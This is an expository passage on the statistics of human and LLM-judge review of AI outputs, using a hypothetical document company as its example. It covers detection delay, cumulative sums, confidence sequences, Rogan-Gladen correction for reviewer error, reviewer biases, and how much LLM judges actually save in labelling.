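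### How long a change can go unseen

At a review rate f, reviewers see each wrong output with probability f. On average, (1 − f)/f errors therefore get through before reviewers find the first one, whatever the error rate. That is 19 errors at a 5% review rate and 49 at 2%.

The delay is much longer for rare errors. Suppose a new fault affects 1 output in 1,000 and the review rate is 2%. Each output has a 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 chance of containing the fault and going to a reviewer, so reviewers first see it after 50,000 outputs on average. For the document company that is five weeks. Dodge used a related calculation to choose f. The chance of seeing no errors among N outputs after the error rate jumps to p is

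(1 − fp)ᴺ.

In this example, the chance that reviewers have seen none of these errors is still 37% after 50,000 outputs and falls to 5% after about 150,000. If even a few such errors would do serious harm, the company can't rely on sampling to find them and needs a specific check.

One error is enough to reveal a new kind of fault, but not to show that existing errors have become more frequent. A cumulative sum, which Hryniewicz lists among the methods for continuous inspection, can detect such a rise. Suppose the high-confidence band normally has a 2% error rate and the team wants to know if it doubles. Each wrong output adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the sum, and each right output subtracts ln(0.98/0.96) = 0.021. If the sum falls below zero, the team resets it to zero. The sum triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold h.

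Each step is the logarithm of the result's probability at a 4% error rate divided by its probability at 2%. This makes the average number of reviews before a false alarm at least eʰ. Setting h to 9.65 makes that average at least 15,600 reviews, or one year at 300 reviews a week. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would come after about 1,200 reviews, or four weeks, during which the band would produce about 640 more errors than usual. A jump to 10% would trigger it after about 190 reviews. The team could lower h for an earlier warning if it can accept more false alarms.

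### Discounting old results and starting again

Under Dodge's plan, reviewers discard all earlier results whenever they find an error. The Beta-binomial estimate, which blends a stratum's past error rate with a prior, gives old results full weight unless the team discounts them. To do this, the team can multiply both the number of reviews and the number of errors by a factor d each week before adding the new ones. With d = 0.9, a result from last week counts 0.9 times as much as a new one, and a result from ten weeks ago counts 0.35 times as much.

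The next table shows what different factors would do in the high-confidence band with 300 reviews a week, leaving out the prior. Each estimate starts from 50 weeks of history at an error rate of 2%, and the rate then rises to 6%.

| Weekly factor | Average estimate four weeks after the rise | Standard error before the rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 0.19 |
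| 0.5 | 5.8% | 0.47 |
| 0 (latest week only) | 6.0% | 0.81 |

A factor of 0.5 responds quickly, but the standard error of its estimate is nearly a quarter of the error rate itself. The right choice depends on how often conditions change. The company could test several factors on its own records by checking how well each would have predicted the following week's errors.

Discounting also changes the estimates for strata that no longer get reviews. Credit notes, which had no errors in 20 reviews, had an estimated error rate of 2.5% with a prior of 5% and κ = 20. After ten weeks without reviews at d = 0.9, the 20 clean results count as only about seven, and the estimate rises to 3.7%. The estimate keeps rising towards 5%, so credit notes may move far enough up the list to get reviews again.

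When a company knows that it has changed the model or the prompt, it can start a new history instead of waiting for the old results to lose weight. Suppose the old version had 60 errors in 3,000 reviews and the new version has 6 in its first 100. Pooling them gives 66/3,100, or 2.1%, which almost completely hides the increase. If the company keeps only the old rate of 2% as a prior with κ = 20, the estimate is (6 + 0.4)/(100 + 20), or 5.3%.

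The new version's confidence scores may also mean something different. If it gives high scores to 9,500 outputs instead of 8,000, the high-confidence band will contain outputs that used to fall in the medium band. The company should therefore pick outputs to review at random across all scores for the first week or two before setting new bands and allocations. Before release, it could also run the new version on documents that reviewers have already checked, which requires no new labels when the answer is a fixed value such as an invoice total.

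### Checking results continually

Changing review rates in response to results means checking the results often, and acting on those checks can bias the estimated error rate. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong. A manager reviews one output and, if it is right, stops and reports an error rate of 0%. If it is wrong, the manager reviews one more and reports the percentage of the two that were wrong. On average, the reported rate is 0.1 × (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100%) = 5.5%, just over half the true rate.

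Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the team calculates it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the team recalculates it after each of ten equal batches of reviews, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and with unlimited checking one will eventually miss. A team that stops as soon as the interval looks good is likely to stop at one of these misses. For the same reason, 50 correct outputs in a row are weak evidence if the team keeps reviewing until it gets such a run. Under Dodge's plan, reviewers reach a run of 50 after 240 outputs on average when the error rate is 5%. The plan still limits residual error because reviewers go back to checking everything when they find another error.

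A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The team can therefore check it as often as it likes and stop at any time. One way to build it uses imaginary bets. To test whether the error rate could be 10%, the team starts with $1 and multiplies it by 1.1 for each right output and by 0.1 for each wrong one. If the rate really is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. The team rules out 10% if the money ever reaches $20, because fair bets starting from $1 have at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there.

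That would take 32 right outputs in a row, compared with 29 for a test with a fixed sample size. The bet does badly if errors occur, because a single wrong output loses 90% of the money. Practical methods therefore average the results of many bets of different sizes. They repeat the test for each possible error rate, and the interval covers the rates that the test doesn't rule out.

### Learned review probabilities with a confidence sequence

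*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with review probabilities that change as labels arrive. LLM judges first score every item. During an initial burn-in period, the method sends items to people at a uniform rate (20% in the main tests) until it has at least 30 human labels.

A model then learns from these labels to predict each item's human label and the uncertainty of that prediction. Each item's review probability is proportional to the predicted standard deviation of its human label, the rule behind Neyman allocation. The method scales the probabilities to average 20% and keeps each one at or above 5%, so no reviewed item has a weight above 20. It updates the predictions every 50 items. Each review probability depends only on earlier labels and on what the judges reported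 before the review, so the weighted results remain unbiased. The method builds the confidence sequence by betting on these results.

One test measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people's preferences in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. The true agreement rate was about 62%. The next table gives the average number of human labels needed for an interval 10 percentage points wide, such as 57% to 67%.

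| Dataset | Quantity measured | Gao and colleagues' method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Agreement with people | about 870 | about 1,100 |
| AllSides | Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 |
| Misinfo | Share of headlines that are misinformation | 616 | 742 |

The saving was 21% on Chatbot Arena and 15% to 17% on the other two. In all these tests, the chance that every interval so far contained the true value stayed above 95%.

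Choosing what to review accounts for less of the saving than readers might expect from the design. In simulated data, reviewing with learned probabilities took 10% fewer labels than reviewing uniformly to get an interval 0.06 wide. When every method used uniform review, Gao and colleagues' way of building the interval took 30% to 36% fewer labels than two other methods to get an interval 0.07 wide. Part of that gain may come from how they set the bets, because a simpler estimator with matched betting did about as well when the predictions were well calibrated.

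The simulations also give teams a reason to be cautious about sending an output to a person whenever LLM judges disagree. Reviewing by disagreement was markedly worse than uniform review for measuring the average, and reviewing by the judges' uncertainty was about the same. Disagreement may still help a team find errors, which the test did not measure.

Checking results continually requires a wider interval. In the simulated data, after 10,000 items at a 20% review rate, the confidence sequence was about 0.054 wide, while an ordinary interval that Gao and colleagues calculated once, at the end, was 0.034 wide. A company that reports only once a week, from a number of reviews fixed in advance, should use the ordinary interval.

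None of the tests involved rare errors. They measured quantities between 0.5 and 0.62, and an interval 0.10 wide would be nearly useless for an error rate of 5.1%. The method also assumes that human labels contain no mistakes and that the population is stable. Gao and colleagues met the second condition by drawing each stream at random from a fixed set of items. If the document company's error rate changed halfway through, the confidence sequence would lose its guarantee and could settle on an average of the old and new rates. The company could start a new sequence with each model version and reduce reviews only when the upper limit fell below its target, but it would still need a way to detect unannounced changes.

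### Finding errors while estimating their total

Researchers also study changing review rates as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts and learns only about the ones played. Tax auditors face a harder version because they must both find unpaid tax and estimate its total. Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on US tax returns from 2006 to 2014. Each method selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

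Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, gives each return a weight that rises with its predicted yield and groups returns with similar weights into strata. It then picks a stratum with probability proportional to the stratum's average weight, and picks a return at random from that stratum. The setting α controls how steeply the weights rise. If the document company kept its three confidence bands as strata and gave each band a weight of e^(αr), where r is the band's error rate, 500 reviews would be divided on average as follows.

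| α | Reviews in high, medium and low bands | Errors caught | Standard error of the error rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167, 167, 167 | 87 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 116, 136, 248 | 115 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 54, 81, 364 | 155 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10, 23, 466 | 189 | 3.6 |

Going from 155 errors to 189 more than doubles the standard error, because hardly any reviews remain for the band with most of the outputs.

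On the tax data, the methods compared like this.

| Method | Tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Highest predicted yield, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
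| Highest predicted yield only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |

Always selecting the tax returns with the highest predicted yield found the most tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the returns varied so much, and the predictions were so imperfect, that this method explored a good deal even though it was not designed to. They warn that it might not do so in a larger population. The same risk applies to the document company, because many of its documents look alike.

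Adaptive bin sampling found nearly as much tax and is unbiased in theory, but its estimates varied about twice as much as those from random audits. A more cautious setting reduced the standard deviation to 24.5% and still found $40.5 million. The estimates are noisy partly because each uses only that year's audits, though this also prevents changes in taxpayers' behaviour between years from biasing them. The two methods based on predicted yield estimate the total from a model trained on earlier years as well, which makes their estimates steadier but biased.

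## Errors made by human reviewers and automated judges

Every method of adjusting review rates uses reviewers' verdicts, and most treat them as correct. But reviewers miss some errors and mark some correct outputs as wrong. Both kinds of mistake enter the error history and affect which outputs people review next.

### What reviewer mistakes do to the error history

Suppose reviewers at the document company catch 80% of the errors they see and wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs. In the high-confidence band, where 2% of outputs are wrong, they flag

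0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.6%

of what they check. The table gives the same calculation for every band.

| Confidence band | Share wrong | Share reviewers flag | False flags, as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 3.6% | 55% |
| Medium | 10% | 9.8% | 18% |
| Low | 40% | 33.2% | 4% |
| All | 5.1% | 6.0% | 32% |

More than half the flags in the high-confidence band are false, because correct outputs there outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. In the low-confidence band, missed errors outnumber false flags, so the recorded error rate is lower than the true one. As a result, the recorded error rates of the two bands differ by a factor of about 9, while the true rates differ by a factor of 20.

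That can lead reviewers to prioritize the wrong band. If an error costs $600 in the high band and $50 in the low band, the expected harm per output is $12 in the high band and $20 in the low band, so the low band should come first. The recorded error rates give $21 for the high band and $17 for the low band, which reverses the order. The recorded rates also understate changes over time. If the high band's true error rate doubled to 4%, its recorded rate would rise only from 3.6% to 5.1%. Even a document type with no errors would have a 96% chance of being flagged at least once in 160 reviews.

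### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let p be the true error rate, s the share of errors that reviewers flag and f the share of correct outputs that they flag. The share they flag overall is m = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

The corrected error rate for the high band is (0.0356 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0156/0.78, or 2%, and for the low band it is 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

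Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, an August 2026 article from the job-search company, derives the variance of the corrected estimate:

[Var(m) + p² Var(s) + (1 − p)² Var(f)]/(s − f)².

With 308 reviews in the high band, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points if reviewers were perfect. With the imperfect reviewers it is 1.4 points, even if the company knows s and f exactly. If the company estimates s from 50 known errors and f from 200 outputs known to be correct, it rises to 1.8 points, nearly as large as the error rate. Almost all of the increase from 1.4 to 1.8 comes from uncertainty in f, because the formula multiplies the variance of s by p², which is tiny. A team correcting the error rate in a safe-looking band should therefore put most of its effort into measuring false flags.

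Choi and colleagues apply the correction to each confidence band, assuming that reviewers are equally accurate in all of them. They also point out that one imperfect label per output isn't enough to determine the true rate if the reviewers' accuracy is unknown.

A second review of flagged outputs adds little work and removes most false flags. The 308 high-band reviews produce about 11 flags, six of them false. If an output counts as wrong only when a second reviewer, equally accurate and working independently, also flags it, the two reviewers together catch 64% of errors and wrongly flag 0.04% of correct outputs. The recorded error rates become 1.3% in the high band and 25.6% in the low band. Both understate the true rates, but they differ by a factor of 19, so they are a much better guide to where the errors are.

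### Measuring reviewers' accuracy

Repeat review is one way to estimate the catch rate s. Two people check the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts, and an expert then decides which flags are real errors. Suppose each reviewer finds 40 real errors, and 32 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 32 of the first one's 40, so the estimated catch rate is 80% and the estimated number of errors is 40/0.80 = 50. But if both reviewers tend to overlook the same faint handwriting, they might each find 40 of the 50 errors and have 38 in common. The estimated catch rate would then be too high, at 95%, and the estimated total too low, at about 42.

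Planting known errors in the queue avoids this problem. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. Outputs that experts have confirmed as correct can be used in the same way to estimate how often reviewers raise false flags. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI checker for research papers in two ways. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 flags, or 83.2%, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors the checker missed. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the checker found 60.0% of them.

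Planted errors must resemble real ones to give a good estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test automated reviewers, and acknowledges that it is unknown how closely they resemble the errors in real papers. The document company could reuse errors from its own history, but reviewers once caught those errors, so the estimated catch rate would probably be too high.

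Reviewers' catch rates for errors in AI-written text vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a check of 50 drafts found one that described procedures nobody had performed. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. Review looks more effective for speech-recognition notes, where it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology. Because results vary this much, the company should measure its own catch rate before relying on a figure like 80%.

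### How the review queue affects reviewers

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because each student was more likely than not to misclassify a cancerous cell.

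The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. One image in three had a known answer, and participants got feedback on those. When 20% of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

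If invoices have a similar effect, reviewers will be less accurate in the high band than in the low one. Suppose they catch only half the errors in the high band and wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs. They would then flag 3.0% of outputs, and a correction that assumes an 80% catch rate would estimate the error rate at 1.2% when it is actually 2%. The company should therefore measure the catch rate separately in each band. Adding 30 planted errors to 300 high-band reviews would raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to about 11%. This would add 10% to the work and might increase false flags. Shuffling the bands into one queue would require no extra reviews, and about 9% of the outputs in it would be wrong under Neyman allocation.

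Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, affects reviewers even when errors are common. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, found that seeing a language model's suggestions made people's labels more like the model's but didn't make the work faster. Scoring the model against these labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories. In a review team, the same deference would make the measured error rate too low. The annotation tasks were subjective, though, and reviewers have less reason to defer when they can check the answer directly, such as a total on an invoice.

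In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of correct ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the higher agreement with wrong answers probably doesn't generalise. Letting people question the model may help only a little. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who questioned the model were more accurate than the model alone, although the model's wrong guesses swayed them less than its right ones.

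A displayed confidence score can also influence reviewers. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that seeing a model's answers with confidence scores made people more confident in their own answers and gradually faster at answering. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that in breast cancer diagnosis, low scores reduced trust and agreement and slowed diagnosis, while high scores slightly increased trust. If document reviewers also check low-confidence outputs more carefully, they will find a larger share of the errors there than in other outputs, and the error history will overstate how well the score predicts errors.

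Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided removes this influence. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw the model's labels only after making their own judgments, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI. An invoice reviewer could type in the total from the scan before seeing the model's figure, though the review would take longer.

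The evidence on fatigue is less direct. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises human-factors research showing that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. If the queue were sorted from low to high confidence, reviewers would reach the safest-looking outputs when they were most tired, which is another reason to shuffle it. The team can measure fatigue by comparing catch rates for planted errors in the first and second halves of a shift. With 100 planted errors in each half, a fall from 80% to 60% would be about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

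### LLM judges as a first screen

An LLM judge can check every output, so people could review only the ones it flags. Suppose a judge flags 40% of the document company's errors and 2% of its correct outputs. Each week it would flag 204 errors and about 190 correct outputs. Reviewers who make no mistakes would catch those 204 errors in about 394 reviews, compared with 200 errors in 500 reviews if they checked the low band. They could use the other 106 reviews for a random sample of the unflagged outputs, which would still contain 306 errors.

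*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-assistance payments, supports keeping some ordinary review. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when ordinary review was added.

Automated reviewers differ widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 61% to 81% of the errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers, while the weakest found under 5%. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

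LLM judges often miss omissions in medicine too. Fox and colleagues, from an AI evaluation company, gave judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (chance is 50%). Listing the facts in the consultation transcript and checking the note for each one worked better, but the two versions they tested detected only 24.6% and 36.9% of notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes.

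People can struggle to spot omissions as well. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the research. For invoices, a fixed list of required fields makes some omissions easy to spot, but a missing line in a table of unknown length is harder to spot.

### Why high agreement can hide a poor judge

The company's judge would be correct on 95.0% of outputs. A judge that passed everything would be correct on 94.9% and catch no errors, so agreement is almost useless for choosing between the two. The gap s − f is more informative because it is 0.38 for the company's judge and 0 for one that passes everything.

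Choi and colleagues use this gap to calculate whether a judge reduces the number of human labels needed to measure an error rate. In their design, the judge marks every output, and people label a separate set to estimate s and f for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Label efficiency is the number of labels that direct random review needs, divided by the number that the judge needs for the same precision:

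p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]².

For the company's judge this is 0.28. Matching 500 direct reviews would take about 1,780 human labels.

Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 model-judge pairs on each benchmark. Only six pairs on MMLU-Pro had a label efficiency above 1, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its label efficiency was only 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as direct review. A judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate, because GPT-5.5 gets 80.5% of the questions right.

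These figures overstate the benefit of automated judges because they treat judging as free and unlimited. When Choi and colleagues include the price of judging, the judge saves money in the six favourable pairs only if a human label costs more than a break-even amount, which ranges from $0.09 to $21.55. The figures also leave out the human reviews needed to find wrong outputs for calibrating the judge. At the document company, finding 50 errors would take about 980 random reviews, which would by themselves measure the error rate more precisely than the usual 500.

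### Why other studies find savings

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. In one example, a study that would need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if an LLM judge also rates 2,000 items. This saving comes from a formula, not an experiment. The formula assumes that human ratings are correct, and the example assumes that the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in them (R² = 0.70). At the company's error rate, a judge would have to catch about 84% of errors and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of correct outputs to reach that R².

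The main difference from the study by Choi and colleagues is in what the human labels do. In Kim's design, as in prediction-powered inference, people rate a random sample of the outputs under study, so their ratings estimate the error rate directly. With a large number of judged outputs, the number of human ratings needed falls towards

n × (1 − R²),

where n is the number needed without a judge. A weak judge therefore saves little, but in theory it doesn't increase the number of ratings. For the company's judge, R² is 0.18. Kim's formula gives about 410 reviews instead of 500, while the Rogan-Gladen design needs about 1,780 with the same judge.

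Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the Rogan-Gladen estimate with prediction-powered inference using the same labels. They prove that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is always less precise when the random samples are large and the judge is imperfect. On Chatbot Arena preference data, with people labelling 10% of each dataset, 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 with the best methods that combined human and judge labels.

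Those datasets had only 41 to 49 human labels each, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed there, perhaps because they were weak and the methods had so few labels for estimating how much weight to give them.

Indeed's account doesn't show a saving either. The company wanted to know what share of certain poor job recommendations it could fix with information it already had. An LLM classified about 4,000 records and put the share at 56.4%. After people checked about 100 records, the Rogan-Gladen correction for the LLM's errors raised the estimate to 66.6% (95% interval 47.9% to 85.3%). If those 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given an interval about half as wide. The article does not compare the correction with using human labels alone.

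Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the error rate in the calibration sample differs from the rate the team wants to measure. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), its average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points when the rates differed, while the paper's own method, which is usually more precise, was off by up to 14 points. The document company could therefore calibrate a judge on a set with many planted errors and use it in a week when few outputs are wrong, if the judge catches real errors as often as planted ones.
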